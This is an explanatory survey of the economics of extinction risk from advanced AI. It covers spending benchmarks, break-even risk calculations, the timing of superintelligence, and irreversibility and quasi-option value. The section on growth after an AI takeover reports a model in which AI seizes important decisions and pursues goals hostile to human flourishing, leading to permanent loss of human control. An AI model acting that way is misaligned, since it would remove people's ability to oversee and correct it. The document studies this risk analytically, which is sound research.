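Spending money may not be the right way to reduce the risk. Joshua Gans, an economist who heard Jones present the work, objected that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow the improvement of AI dramatically. People would then lose the benefits of AI while they waited, and a research budget would be small compared with that loss. Lashkari asked whether spending to reduce the risk can be separated from the choice of how intensively to develop AI, since most of the proposals in a 2024 paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues would also affect AI development. Jones's slides list slowing down as one possible strategy. He treated the choice between growth and risk separately in 2024, and here he takes the arrival of advanced AI as given.

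### What people gave up for Covid

Jones uses the Covid-19 pandemic to check the large numbers. The virus killed 1.3 million Americans, a mortality rate of around 0.3% by his account, and people cut back their activity so much that the economy lost nearly 4% of GDP. He suggests that spending a comparable sum to reduce AI risk therefore isn't strange. A 2020 model by Jones, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, which assumed that 0.44% of people would die, implied that society would pay 28% of a year's GDP to avoid the pandemic.

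Jones admits that the analogy has many limitations. The pandemic was short, and few people think the 4% loss of output was well chosen. Nobody agreed to that loss, either. Some of it came from people protecting themselves, some from official closures, and some from frightened customers staying away, which may have saved nobody. The 0.3% is the share of people who died despite all this. The comparison leaves out the deaths that were avoided, which were the benefit gained in return for the lost output.

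Suppose the cutbacks prevented as many deaths as occurred, an assumption generous to the policy. Americans then gave up about $3,400 each to lower their risk by 0.3 percentage points, or $1.1 million for each life saved. That is a ninth of the VSL that Jones uses. The same rate would justify spending 13% of one year's GDP to remove a 1% risk, or 1.3% a year for a decade. So the Covid comparison supports spending around 1% of GDP, if it supports anything, and does not support 15.8%.

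The economist Judith Chevalier (2025) argues in *Existential AI risk* that Covid is a poor guide to what people will pay to reduce the risk of extinction. People who stayed at home during the pandemic got much of the benefit themselves, and a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first, but a country that makes AI safer does so for everyone, including countries that paid nothing.

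### The price implied by asteroid defence

Chevalier bases her calculation on a closer parallel, asteroid defense. A large enough asteroid could kill everyone, and no country can keep the protection to itself. The United States has been paying for this protection since 2015, when NASA began work on a mission to knock an asteroid off course. The mission succeeded in 2022.

1. An asteroid that might end civilisation strikes about once in 700,000 years. One that could destroy a city or region strikes about once in 20,000 years, with a 2% chance of hitting the United States. Together these give a yearly risk to Americans of about 2.4 in a million.
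2. She guesses that the programme has permanently halved this. Over the ten-year horizon that Jones uses, the reduction is 12 in a million.
3. For 340 million people, that is about 4,000 lives saved on average.
4. The programme has cost, on a generous count, $3 billion.

Dividing the cost by the number of lives gives about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for the same horizon. Using Chevalier's figure in Jones's condition for spending nothing reduces the 3 to 0.3, even without the correction for ten years, so the baseline answer is again zero.

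Chevalier acknowledges that a government paying $0.75 million to save a life, like the regulator choosing an arsenic limit, shows only that the life is worth *at least* that much to it. The figure is also a ceiling only if Congress could have bought more protection at the same price and declined. To treat it as one, Chevalier assumes constant returns, meaning that the next dollar would have done as much good as the last. If the next dollar would have done less, the implied value is higher. She adds that the deflection may have gone better than anyone expected when Congress approved the money. She still thinks spending is low by the standard of the VSL, and she finds Europe's spending about as far below its own, lower benchmark.

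The result is strange because asteroid defence is popular. In a 2023 Pew survey, only 9% of Americans thought NASA shouldn't do it. Chevalier offers two explanations. People may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of everyone's separate deaths, in which case adding up VSLs is a mistake. Or they may want protection but be unable to tell whether $300 million a year is a lot or a little against a risk of a few in a million. The Ontario survey makes the second explanation more plausible. If it is right, the asteroid budget is evidence of how well people understand small probabilities, not of what they would pay if they understood them. The budget is still a fair warning about politics, because spending several per cent of GDP on AI safety would far exceed what any government has spent on asteroid defence, and the asteroid risk is easier to calculate and fix.

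### Shulman and Thornley's programme

A government can list possible safety measures, estimate their costs, and check whether they pass a cost-benefit test without first working out the best share of GDP to spend. Shulman and Thornley do this for the United States in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, covering nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together. They want to show longtermists, people who care especially about the distant future, that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more than governments now do.

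Shulman and Thornley begin with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risk of catastrophe over the next hundred years, which are 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from full-scale nuclear war. Together, these give a 17% chance of at least one such catastrophe in the century, or 1.85% in a decade if the risk is constant. Shulman and Thornley count a catastrophe as global if it kills at least 5 billion people. Since the world has fewer than 9 billion people, each American's risk of dying in such a catastrophe during the decade is about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

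Their list includes vaccines for the families of viruses most likely to cause pandemics, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, arms-control work and research on AI safety. They cost it at less than $400 billion over ten years and assume that it would lower the chance of a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit follows in a few lines:

- Each American's risk falls by 0.055 points, which saves 181,500 American lives on average.
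- At $7 million a life, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, that is worth $1.27 trillion.
- Treating all the lives as saved at the end of the decade, and discounting at 7% a year, brings it down to $646 billion.
- About 80% of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive in 2025.

The programme's benefits exceed its costs even on these terms. The benefits are more than 20 times the costs with the department's central value of $11.8 million, a 3% discount rate, and the 0.5-point reduction that Shulman and Thornley consider most likely.

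They avoid the mistake over periods because they compare a total cost with a total benefit. They are also far more optimistic about what the money would achieve. At Jones's baseline effectiveness, $400 billion would lower the risk from AI by less than 0.005 percentage points, so their assumption is more than 20 times as favourable, though it covers a different set of dangers. To support it, they imagine a huge number of worlds that match ours in everything we know and vary in what we don't. They claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of these worlds, and they call this a low bar. It may well be, but a reader who put the figure at one in 2,000 would have no way to settle the disagreement. At that figure, the programme fails the cost-benefit test with the $7 million value and a 7% discount rate, though it still passes with the central value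 and a 3% rate.

Their case is strongest for the pandemic measures, which take up most of the money. Pandemics about as bad as Covid have come roughly once a century, and one estimate put the cost of Covid to the United States at $16 trillion. Cutting the yearly chance of another from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures cost. This calculation doesn't require guessing the odds of something that has never happened. The AI spending has no comparable evidence behind it, but it would cost no more than $10 billion over the decade. It would pay for itself, even counting only Americans now living, if it alone lowered the risk of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 50,000. Someone quite sceptical about both AI risk and safety research could still accept that it would do so. The argument for spending billions is therefore much stronger than the argument for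 spending trillions based on Jones's model.

### Why governments spend less

In May 2026 Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, gave a lecture on the subject for a general audience at the University of Tasmania, which the Australian Treasury published as *The economics of human extinction* (2026). He cited Jones for the claim that the standard valuation already supports heavy spending, and repeated the Covid comparison. He gave Jones's baseline as "above 8 per cent" of GDP, but that is the average of the simulations, and the baseline is 15.8%. The mistake is easy to make because Jones's own conclusion attaches the 8% to the baseline assumptions.

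Leigh's additions mostly concern incentives. He described the chance of extinction as depending on a stock of dangerous capability and a stock of defences. Companies earn money from capability, while a good safeguard helps their rivals as much as themselves, so markets produce too much capability and too few defences. A country that pays for safety also protects every other country for free. A government that prevents a disaster has nothing to show voters afterwards. People not yet born can't vote or pay for protection, though this matters only to those who think their interests count.

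In Jones's model, everyone spends the same share at once, and each person's money lowers the risk for all. A purely selfish person deciding alone would bear the full cost of his contribution and get about one part in 340 million of the benefit to Americans, so he would give nothing, however large his VSL. A state can solve this problem at home by taxing everyone, but nobody can tax all states. Chevalier also fears that if rich countries hold back their AI development, others may speed up to collect the profits, and the risk might not fall at all. Shulman and Thornley argue that a programme that cost $1 trillion and lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone on their conservative figures, but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the bill.

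Poor counts of actual spending make it hard to say how far it falls short. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a regularly updated list of organisations that pay for the work, warns that its figures are often best guesses from public information and that it counts some money twice. Counting staff is no easier. A commenter on *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* who had worked at a research centre listed with 25 staff thought perhaps a quarter of them did relevant work. The same commenter asked why the total included Google DeepMind's safety staff but not those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, a large funder formerly known as Open Philanthropy, says that AI safety remains underfunded relative to the risks, but it has an interest in persuading other donors to join it.

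Investment in AI itself is better documented than spending on AI safety. Goldman Sachs expects AI investment to reach $1 trillion worldwide in 2026, including $581 billion in the United States. Jones's $100 billion is about a sixth of the US figure, and his 15.8% of GDP, about $4.7 trillion a year, would be eight times that figure. Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion, spread over ten years, would be less than 0.2% of US AI investment each year.

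## When would the benefits of AI justify a risk of extinction?

Jones's spending model assumes that advanced AI will arrive and includes only its dangers. A government that could stop AI development would also have to consider the benefits people would forgo, such as higher incomes and possibly longer lives. Several economists and one philosopher have calculated how large a risk of extinction those benefits could justify.

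### The break-even risk

Let U₀ be people's welfare without the technology and U₁ their welfare with it if all goes well, and count extinction as zero. If the technology kills everyone with probability δ, building it gives an expected welfare of (1 − δ)·U₁. That is better than U₀ as long as δ is below the break-even risk,

δ* = 1 − U₀/U₁.

The largest risk of extinction that a technology would justify depends only on the ratio of welfare with the technology to welfare without it. A technology that raised welfare by a quarter would justify a risk of up to 20%, whatever the size of the population.

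Suppose welfare today is 6 units and consumption, c, is 1, as in the earlier examples. The table compares the utility function from those examples, 7 − 1/c, with logarithmic utility, 6 + ln c. Under logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare.

| If all goes well | Break-even risk, utility 7 − 1/c | Break-even risk, logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption rises tenfold | 13% | 28% |
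| Consumption rises a thousandfold | 14.3% | 54% |
| Consumption rises without limit | 14.3% | Any risk short of certainty |
| Life is twice as long, consumption unchanged | 50% | 50% |

The 14.3% is the 1 in 7 limit from the earlier example. Logarithmic utility has no such limit, so a large enough gain in consumption can justify almost any risk of extinction. Doubling the length of life doubles welfare to 12 under either utility function. These figures are illustrations rather than estimates, since nobody knows how AI would change consumption or the length of life.

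The condition "if all goes well" also raises the break-even risks. Suppose that AI has only a 50% chance of raising consumption tenfold if everyone survives, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Average welfare after survival is then 6.45 instead of 6.9, and the break-even risk under the first function falls from 13% to 7%.

### Higher incomes and longer lives

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper finalized in 2024, Jones (2023) makes the same comparison for a growing economy. He values a year of life at about $250,000, or six times yearly consumption per person. He adds up the welfare of everyone alive at each date, including people born later. His discount rate is 1% a year after allowing for births, and a death rate of 1% a year brings the effective rate to 2%. Consumption grows by 2% a year without AI. With AI, it grows by 10% a year or, in the extreme case, immediately becomes infinite.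 Society faces the extinction risk once, when it adopts AI.

For the utility function 7 − 1/c, total welfare when consumption grows at a rate g is

7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + g).

This comes to 325 without AI and 341.7 with 10% growth, so the break-even risk is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. Infinite consumption gives 350 and a break-even risk of 7.1%. Both risks are lower than those in the first table because people in this model would become much richer even without AI.

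The next table gives Jones's results. The coefficient γ is the percentage by which the value of an extra dollar falls when consumption rises by 1%. It is 1 for logarithmic utility and 2 for the utility function 7 − 1/c.

| Utility function | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly logarithmic (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
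| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

If AI also halves mortality, life expectancy in the model rises from 100 years to 200. As Jones puts it, longer lives are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, so they don't lose value as people get richer. Nearly all of the 29% comes from this. By the same formula, halving mortality with no faster growth at all would justify a risk of 26%. (The figure is not 50%, as in the first table, because Jones discounts the added years.)

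Jones's only support for the assumption about mortality is AI's use in drug discovery and similar work. The break-even risk also depends on whether people could get the same medicine more safely. If less dangerous AI could halve mortality, welfare without the risky technology would be 438 instead of 325. The risky technology would raise it only to 458, so the break-even risk would fall back to about 4%.

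In a simpler version of the model, society chooses how long to run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year at a constant yearly risk of extinction. Society should run it until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. At a yearly risk of 1%, that ratio is ten, and a year of life is worth six today, so society should start. Under logarithmic utility, the value of life rises so slowly that society runs the AI for 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold, and the total risk reaches 33%. With γ = 2, society stops after four and a half years, when consumption is up 57% and the total risk is 4%. At a yearly risk of 2%, the ratio is five, which is already below today's value, so society should never start, even with logarithmic utility. Jones calls the two yearly risks "completely made up", but they show that a difference no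 expert could measure can determine whether society should run the AI at all.

Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the risk worth taking. When Jones lowers the discount rate to slightly below zero, the break-even risk for infinite consumption with γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction destroys more. If AI also halves mortality, the same change raises the break-even risk from 30% to 91%. Jones holds the birth rate fixed in this case, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. In his alternative example, with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, doubling the length of life justifies a risk of only 50%. The 91% figure therefore depends on counting the additional people that faster population growth would produce.

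### Growth after an AI takeover

Jones treats extinction as a single gamble at the start. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, separate the ways in which it could happen. They start from transformative AI, which could do every economically valuable task better than people, and assign four probabilities:

- p₁, that such AI arrives within a given period;
- p₂, that it then takes over the important decisions;
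- p₃, that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start;
- p₄, that its goals are good at first but it can't correct them when circumstances change.

Growiec and Prettner count permanent loss of human control as doom, along with extinction, and calculate the probability of doom as p₁·p₂·p₃ + p₁·p₂·(1 − p₃)·p₄. If each of the four probabilities were 50%, the result would be about 19%. They assume that explosive growth requires an AI takeover, because human decision-makers would otherwise hold the economy back. In their model, people therefore can't get most of the economic gain without risking doom.

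They compare 1.75% growth without a takeover with growth of 5% to 40% after one. At 30% growth and a discount rate of 1%, the highest tolerable risk of immediate extinction is 69% with logarithmic utility and about 0.0007%, or 1 in 140,000, with the equivalent of γ = 2. They also calculate how long faster growth would have to last for people to accept guaranteed extinction at the end of it. At 20% growth, it would have to last 104 years with logarithmic utility and 1,191 years with γ = 2. A century is enough partly because, at a 1% discount rate, welfare 104 years away counts for only about a third as much as welfare today.

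The 1 in 140,000 figure is thousands of times smaller than Jones's figures for the same γ, apparently because of a choice of units. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of what a person needs to survive, and with γ = 2 their utility function is 1 − 1/C. Their results imply a starting consumption of about 47,000, which looks like dollars a year rather than a multiple of subsistence. People at that level already have 99.998% of the maximum utility, so AI can add almost nothing to it. This starting value also makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption instead of six.

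With a starting value of 7, which would match Jones's valuation of a year of life, the tolerable risk would be about 4.8% and the acceptable date of extinction would be about 310 years away. Growiec and Prettner conclude that society should often prefer not to develop transformative AI if it can't remove the danger. With this starting value, their conclusion still holds for someone who accepts the estimates they cite, such as Ord's 10%, but not for someone who thinks the risk is 1%.

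### Faster science and engineered pandemics

Even if a government cannot refuse a technology, it may be able to affect how soon it arrives. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, asks whether faster scientific progress is worthwhile if it also lets terrorists design deadly viruses sooner. He leaves out the dangers of AI itself because private laboratories drive AI progress more than the academic institutions he studies do.

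Clancy weighs the past benefits of science for income and health against forecasts from a tournament with 170 participants, half of them experts on the risks and half "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. If there were no danger to civilisation as a whole, faster science would be worthwhile as long as it raised the yearly death rate by less than roughly 0.15 percentage points, or about 12 million deaths a year at today's population. Both groups forecast substantially fewer.

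The possible end of civilisation makes the answer much less certain. The experts' forecasts of yearly extinction risk are 140 times the superforecasters'. On the experts' figures, one version of the model counts against faster science if the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. On the superforecasters' figures, which Clancy leans towards, the future would have to be worth vastly more. At an effective discount rate of 2%, like Jones's, an endless future at today's level of welfare is worth only 50 years of that welfare. Someone who discounts at that rate could therefore support faster science even on the experts' forecasts, but not someone who barely discounts.

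### Bostrom's 97%

The philosopher Nick Bostrom helped to make extinction risk a subject of academic study, mostly by stressing the huge number of people who might live in the future. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, leaves those people out and asks what would be best for people now alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average. Superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would let them keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, building it now lengthens the average life when

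(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. This is the break-even formula with years of life in place of welfare.

The figure depends on the 1,400 years and on valuing the last of them as highly as the first. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 33%. If people discounted later years by 3%, one of the rates that Bostrom uses in later versions, it would be 44% even with the full 1,400. Bostrom also says that few people would accept a coin flip between twice their remaining years and immediate death, but the 50% in the first table implies that they should. The curve he then uses for the falling value of extra years doesn't fully fix this, because it still justifies a 40% chance of death in return for doubling a life of known length.

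Bostrom treats the choice between launching now and never launching as only a starting point. In his next model, safety research lowers the risk each year while people keep dying of other causes. If the risk falls by 10% of its level each year, the best time to launch under his formula is when it reaches 18.6%. Above that level, a year of research reduces the risk by enough to outweigh the year's deaths from other causes. If the risk starts at 50%, the wait is about nine years. A 3% discount rate lowers the threshold to about 15% and lengthens the wait to about eleven years.

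*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* expects research to be most productive in the first months after superintelligence exists but before it is widely deployed, since researchers could then study the real system. Its advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards the capability and then perhaps pausing for months or a few years. The paper says that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and a note to the online forum version adds that anyone choosing the best timeline would also have to consider important factors it leaves out. An earlier paper, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), found that risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept larger ones.

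### Whose risk and whose gain

Except for some of Bostrom's later discussion, these calculations treat humanity as one person choosing for himself, but break-even risks vary from person to person. If everyone's consumption became unlimited, the function 7 − 1/c would justify a 14% risk for a person with average American consumption, 29% for someone with half as much, and 7% for someone with twice as much. Jones notes that poorer people would be more willing to gamble. But the function is fitted to American safety choices and can't determine what risk the world should take. It wrongly implies that life is worse than death for anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. Billions of people live on less and want to go on living.

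People of different ages should also want different launch dates. In Bostrom's timing model, with the same 10% yearly progress in safety, someone with five years left should want to launch at a risk of 65%, while someone with sixty years left should wait until it is 13%. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict and argues that giving priority to people who are worse off, including the old and sick, would favour an earlier launch.

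The people who gain may also be only a small fraction of those put at risk. Suppose that AI gives unlimited consumption to one person in a hundred and leaves everyone else as they are. Average consumption is then unlimited, so an analyst who looks only at that figure would accept a 14.3% risk. But average welfare rises only from 6 to 6.01, which justifies a risk of 1 in 601, and 99% of people would have no reason to accept any risk. Measuring the benefit in years of life obscures this unequal distribution much more. If only a tenth of the population received the 1,400-year lives, the average would still rise from 40 years to 176, which would justify a 77% risk of killing everyone.

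A few people may decide for everyone whether to take the risk. Growiec and Prettner note that the leaders of AI companies have probably been less cautious than average, and may feel forced to take risks because their rivals will. They suggest that logarithmic utility could represent a society where these pressures affect decisions. That may help predict what companies will do, but it doesn't justify applying the leaders' risk tolerance to everyone else.

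A break-even risk is a limit for the technology as a whole, but no single company controls the total, and several companies could each impose the full acceptable risk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would tolerate a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, warns against applying such a limit separately to every new model. If each release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

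Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, also objects that nobody has asked the people at risk. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, but a surgical patient can refuse. Häggström concedes that giving every person on Earth a veto would block almost any large project. *Full speed ahead!*, his reply to Bostrom, instead calls for democratic consent from a solid majority of the world's population. He expects most people would reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for a thousand-year life.

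He gives no survey evidence for that prediction, and the break-even calculations suggest that poor or elderly voters might accept more risk than he expects if they believed they would share in the gains. A vote would at least show whether they believed it. But it would not mean that everyone had consented, because people who voted no would still face the risk.

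## What changes when the harm cannot be undone?

Calculating a break-even risk means comparing building a technology now with never building it. But governments can often wait and decide once they know more. Waiting would have little point if they could undo a mistake, because they could build the technology at once and withdraw it if a danger appeared. If the technology might cause irreversible harm, a loss that no later action or payment can undo, waiting can be the best choice even when the technology's expected benefits exceed its expected costs.

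### The value of waiting to learn

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed how to calculate the value of waiting. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, retells their example of a virgin redwood forest that officials could preserve for recreation or open to clear-cutting. If they preserve the forest, they can still allow logging later, but they cannot restore it once it is cut down. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a proposed ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that a planner who replaces uncertain quantities with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if indifferent to risk.

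Quasi-option value is Arrow and Fisher's term for the gain from keeping a choice open when more will be known later. Suppose a technology yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods but has a 20% chance of being dangerous, in which case using it causes a permanent loss of 70. People will know whether it is dangerous by the start of the second period.

- Using it from the start is worth 20 − 0.2 × 70 = 6.
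- Never using it is worth 0.
- Waiting, then using it only if it is safe, is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8.

Waiting is best. An analyst who ignores learning misses this because the only delay he considers is starting in the second period whatever happens, which is worth 10 − 14 = −4. Using the technology now is worth 6 and never using it is worth 0, so he recommends using it now.

*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) defines the term as the value of holding back now if the later decision can use the new information, minus that value if it can't. Here that is 8 − 0 = 8. Arrow and Fisher proposed charging it as a kind of tax on the irreversible choice. The tax lowers the value of that choice from 6 to −2, below the 0 for holding back, so even the analyst who ignores learning would hold back.

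The net advantage of waiting is 8 − 6 = 2, which is less than the quasi-option value of 8. According to Fisher and Hanemann, the economist Myrick Freeman confused the two in 1984 and wrongly concluded that quasi-option value could be negative. If the loss were 40 instead of 70, the quasi-option value would still be positive, at 6, but using the technology now would be worth 12 and waiting only 8. In this example, waiting is best only if the loss is above 60. Arrow and Fisher claimed only that irreversibility reduces an action's benefits, which officials then weigh against its costs as usual, so an irreversible action can still be justified.

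Fisher and Hanemann agree with Freeman that quasi-option value is a result of a well-structured analysis, not an input to it. An analyst who includes "wait, then decide" among the options has already counted this value, and would count it twice by adding a premium for irreversibility.

### When waiting teaches nothing

The answer depends on what people can learn and how they can learn it. The table also includes a trial at a tenth of full scale, which yields 1 per period.

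| | Use fully now | Start with a trial | Hold back at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time reveals the danger | 6 | 7.8 | **8** |
| Time reveals the danger, and stopping after one period halves the loss | **11** | 8.3 | 8 |
| Nothing reveals the danger in time | **6** | 0.6 | 0 |
| Only use reveals the danger, and a trial risks a tenth of the loss | 6 | **7.8** | 0 |
| Only use reveals the danger, and a trial risks the whole loss | **6** | −3 | 0 |

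If people can stop half the harm once they discover it, they should start at once. If nothing will reveal the danger in time, waiting gives up 10 without changing the odds. A delay is therefore justified only if there is reason to expect that people will know more by the end of it and will act on what they learn.

When only use reveals the danger, holding back has no quasi-option value. Fisher and Hanemann call this dependent learning and give the example of oil off the California coast, where a company drills exploratory wells to find out whether a field is worth developing. They think independent learning is more common when the uncertainty concerns damage to nature. Biologists, for example, can study the medicinal properties of a forest's plants without felling the forest. When learning depends on use, the right amount of early use depends on how much a small trial reveals. Freeman assumed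 that any development, however small, would reveal everything.

Some learning about AI is dependent and some is not. Researchers can study today's systems without building more dangerous ones, but Bostrom expects safety research to be most productive once superintelligence exists. If he is right, much of the learning is dependent, and a long wait before building superintelligence is worth less. A trial would then be useful only if it risked less than full deployment. A drilling company can limit a spill by drilling only one well, but a single AI system capable of killing everyone might do so during the trial. The table's last row shows this case.

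### Acemoglu and Lensman's slow adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply this reasoning to a technology, such as generative AI, that could spread through the whole economy. It improves faster than the technology it replaces, but it may turn out to have many harmful uses, an outcome they call a disaster. If that happens, sectors that have adopted it suffer damage in proportion to its power, and some can't switch back. For instance, schools might be unable to give up language models even after it became clear that the models harmed learning.

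If the technology suits every sector equally well, a sector should adopt it when

Q_N − Q_O > μ·λ·η·[Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)·Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

Q_O is the sector's output with the old technology and Q_N is its output with the new one, so the left side is the yearly gain from switching. On the right, μ is the probability that a disaster lies ahead, λ is the yearly rate at which it would then arrive, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The bracket is what the sector would lose if it were stuck with the new technology, which is the output it could have had from the old technology plus the amount by which the damage exceeds the new technology's output. Damage is δ times the new technology's output, ρ is the discount rate, and g_O and g_N are the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

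In the model, η is the only reason for caution. If η were zero, the right side would also be zero. Every sector should then switch to the new technology as soon as it was better, however bad a disaster would be, because the sector could switch back the moment the disaster struck.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the old technology grows by 2% a year, a disaster would do damage worth one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors would be stuck with the new technology after a disaster. The probability that a disaster is coming, μ, starts at 20% and falls with each year that passes without one, to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. Sectors where a disaster would do little damage adopt the new technology first, and adoption then accelerates. The last sectors should adopt it after about 40 years if it grows by 2.6% a year, but after almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%.

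Under the formula, faster growth makes the first sectors switch sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18, but it is a reason to adopt the technology more slowly in sectors where the damage would be large. This is because the damage grows with the technology. At a 4% discount rate, a permanent loss that starts at $1 a year is equivalent to losing $71 today if it grows by 2.6% a year, and $500 if it grows by 3.8%. Waiting a year forgoes only that year's gain, so in these sectors faster growth increases the loss from being stuck with the technology more than the loss from waiting.

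The result holds only if the damage is at least as large as the sector's output. If the damage is smaller, faster growth speeds up adoption. The waits are also long because the example starts with the two technologies equally good, so delay sacrifices almost nothing in the early years. If the new technology were 50% better from the start, the same formula with 2.6% growth implies that the first sectors would switch immediately and the last after about 29 years.

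Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. They argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, though they note that early use could also teach more or raise the risk. They also assume that the rate at which a disaster would arrive stays the same as the technology becomes more powerful. This fits AI less well, because years without a disaster are reassuring only if the danger was already present, and the safety of today's systems is weak evidence about much more capable ones.

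The model also treats damage as lost output and assumes that people are neutral towards risk. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a paper from Resources for the Future, concludes that the prospect of learning justifies more caution in more cases than economists had recognised, but not when people are very unwilling to trade consumption in one period for consumption in another.

Companies will adopt the technology sooner than is best for society if they bear only part of the damage. In one illustration, companies count only the square root of the social damage, so they treat damage of four times output as if it were twice output. Under the formula, the last sectors then adopt after about 31 years instead of 43. A tax set separately for each sector's use of the technology could correct this, but a uniform tax can't change the order in which sectors adopt. Social media companies, for example,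 might adopt early because they profit from AI-made disinformation, even if it is disastrous for democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest barring the sectors with the largest potential harm from using the technology until the danger looks small enough.

### Money and lives lost by waiting

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) argues that regulators who know little about the size or likelihood of an irreversible harm should buy an "option" to prevent it later. This is his precautionary principle for irreversible harms. He has a separate principle for catastrophic harms, under which regulators take special precautions against the worst case. He points out in his 2008 essay that losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible but does not justify elaborate precautions. Extinction is both irreversible and catastrophic, and the two properties enter the calculation separately. The size of the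 harm determines how much is lost, and its irreversibility determines whether people can learn of the danger and still avoid it.

Sunstein also points out that every act is irreversible in a sense, because time runs one way. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon can never get the afternoon back. A government deciding about AI could therefore describe almost any option as irreversible, including caution. The government can't undo the harm itself, recover money spent on precautions, or bring back people whom a delayed technology would have saved.

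Pindyck (1990) stresses in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* that companies can rarely recover what they invest, but can often postpone investing until they know more. The same argument can favour postponing a precaution. Suppose the 20% danger of losing 70 exists whether or not anyone adopts the technology, and a safeguard costing 10 would remove it. Buying the safeguard now is worth 0.2 × 70 − 10 = 4. If research will soon show whether the danger is real, and the harm can't happen before then, waiting is worth 0.2 × (70 − 10) = 12, because the safeguard is bought only if the danger is real. Buying now is better only if a real danger has more than a two in three chance of striking before the research is finished.

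Posner argued that cutting greenhouse gas emissions early preserves the option of slowing global warming later at a lower cost. Sunstein agrees that much of the harm from emissions is irreversible, but replies that cutting them also uses capital that can't be recovered, and may lead countries to build nuclear plants with irreversible risks of their own. He still thinks the irreversible losses from climate change justify larger cuts. Money spent on AI safety research can't be recovered either, but the research produces the information that makes waiting useful. Postponing the research would also delay that information, so the case for delay is weaker than for expensive equipment that might turn out to be unnecessary.

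Deaths caused by delaying advanced AI are as permanent as deaths caused by AI. Suppose a year's delay would cause 100,000 American deaths because new medicines would arrive later. The delay would prevent more American deaths than it caused if it lowered extinction risk by more than 100,000 in 340 million, or about 0.03 percentage points. The value of a statistical life cancels out of this comparison, which counts only Americans now alive. Adding a premium for irreversible harm only to the deaths from AI would treat equally permanent losses differently.

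If a delay proves too harmful, the people who survive it can still end it, but nobody can reverse an extinction. Quasi-option value measures this difference by the choices that remain, without giving extra weight to the deaths themselves.

### When nobody is left to choose

In the two-period example, people who suffered the loss of 70 carried on and even collected the second period's benefit. Extinction would end everything instead. Let F be the value of everything after the first period if people survive without the technology, and suppose that in the dangerous case using it kills everyone at the end of that period. Waiting gives up 10 now and preserves F in the dangerous case. In the safe case, people have the same future from the second period on whether they waited or not. Waiting is therefore better when

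0.2 × F > 10, or F > 50.

The technology's benefits after the first period largely determine a break-even risk, but they don't appear in this condition because a short wait doesn't forfeit them if the technology is safe. The condition assumes that waiting always reveals the danger. If waiting revealed only half of the dangerous cases, F would have to be roughly 100.

Cost-benefit analysis can handle irreversibility up to this point, provided the analyst sets out the decisions in order, including what people will know and which choices they will still have at each one. A single comparison of average benefits with average costs is not enough. The analyst still has to supply F. For a forest, this might be the value of future visits, but for humanity it covers everything that anyone would later have done or enjoyed, and its size depends heavily on how the analyst counts people who are not yet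 born.

Regulators also lose their usual source of evidence, which is past harm. Wage studies rely on counts of workers who have died, and safety rules often follow accidents. After human extinction, nobody would be left to correct the estimates, so any warning has to come from research, near misses or smaller disasters. Smaller disasters may still kill many people, and they are informative only if they resemble the larger one.

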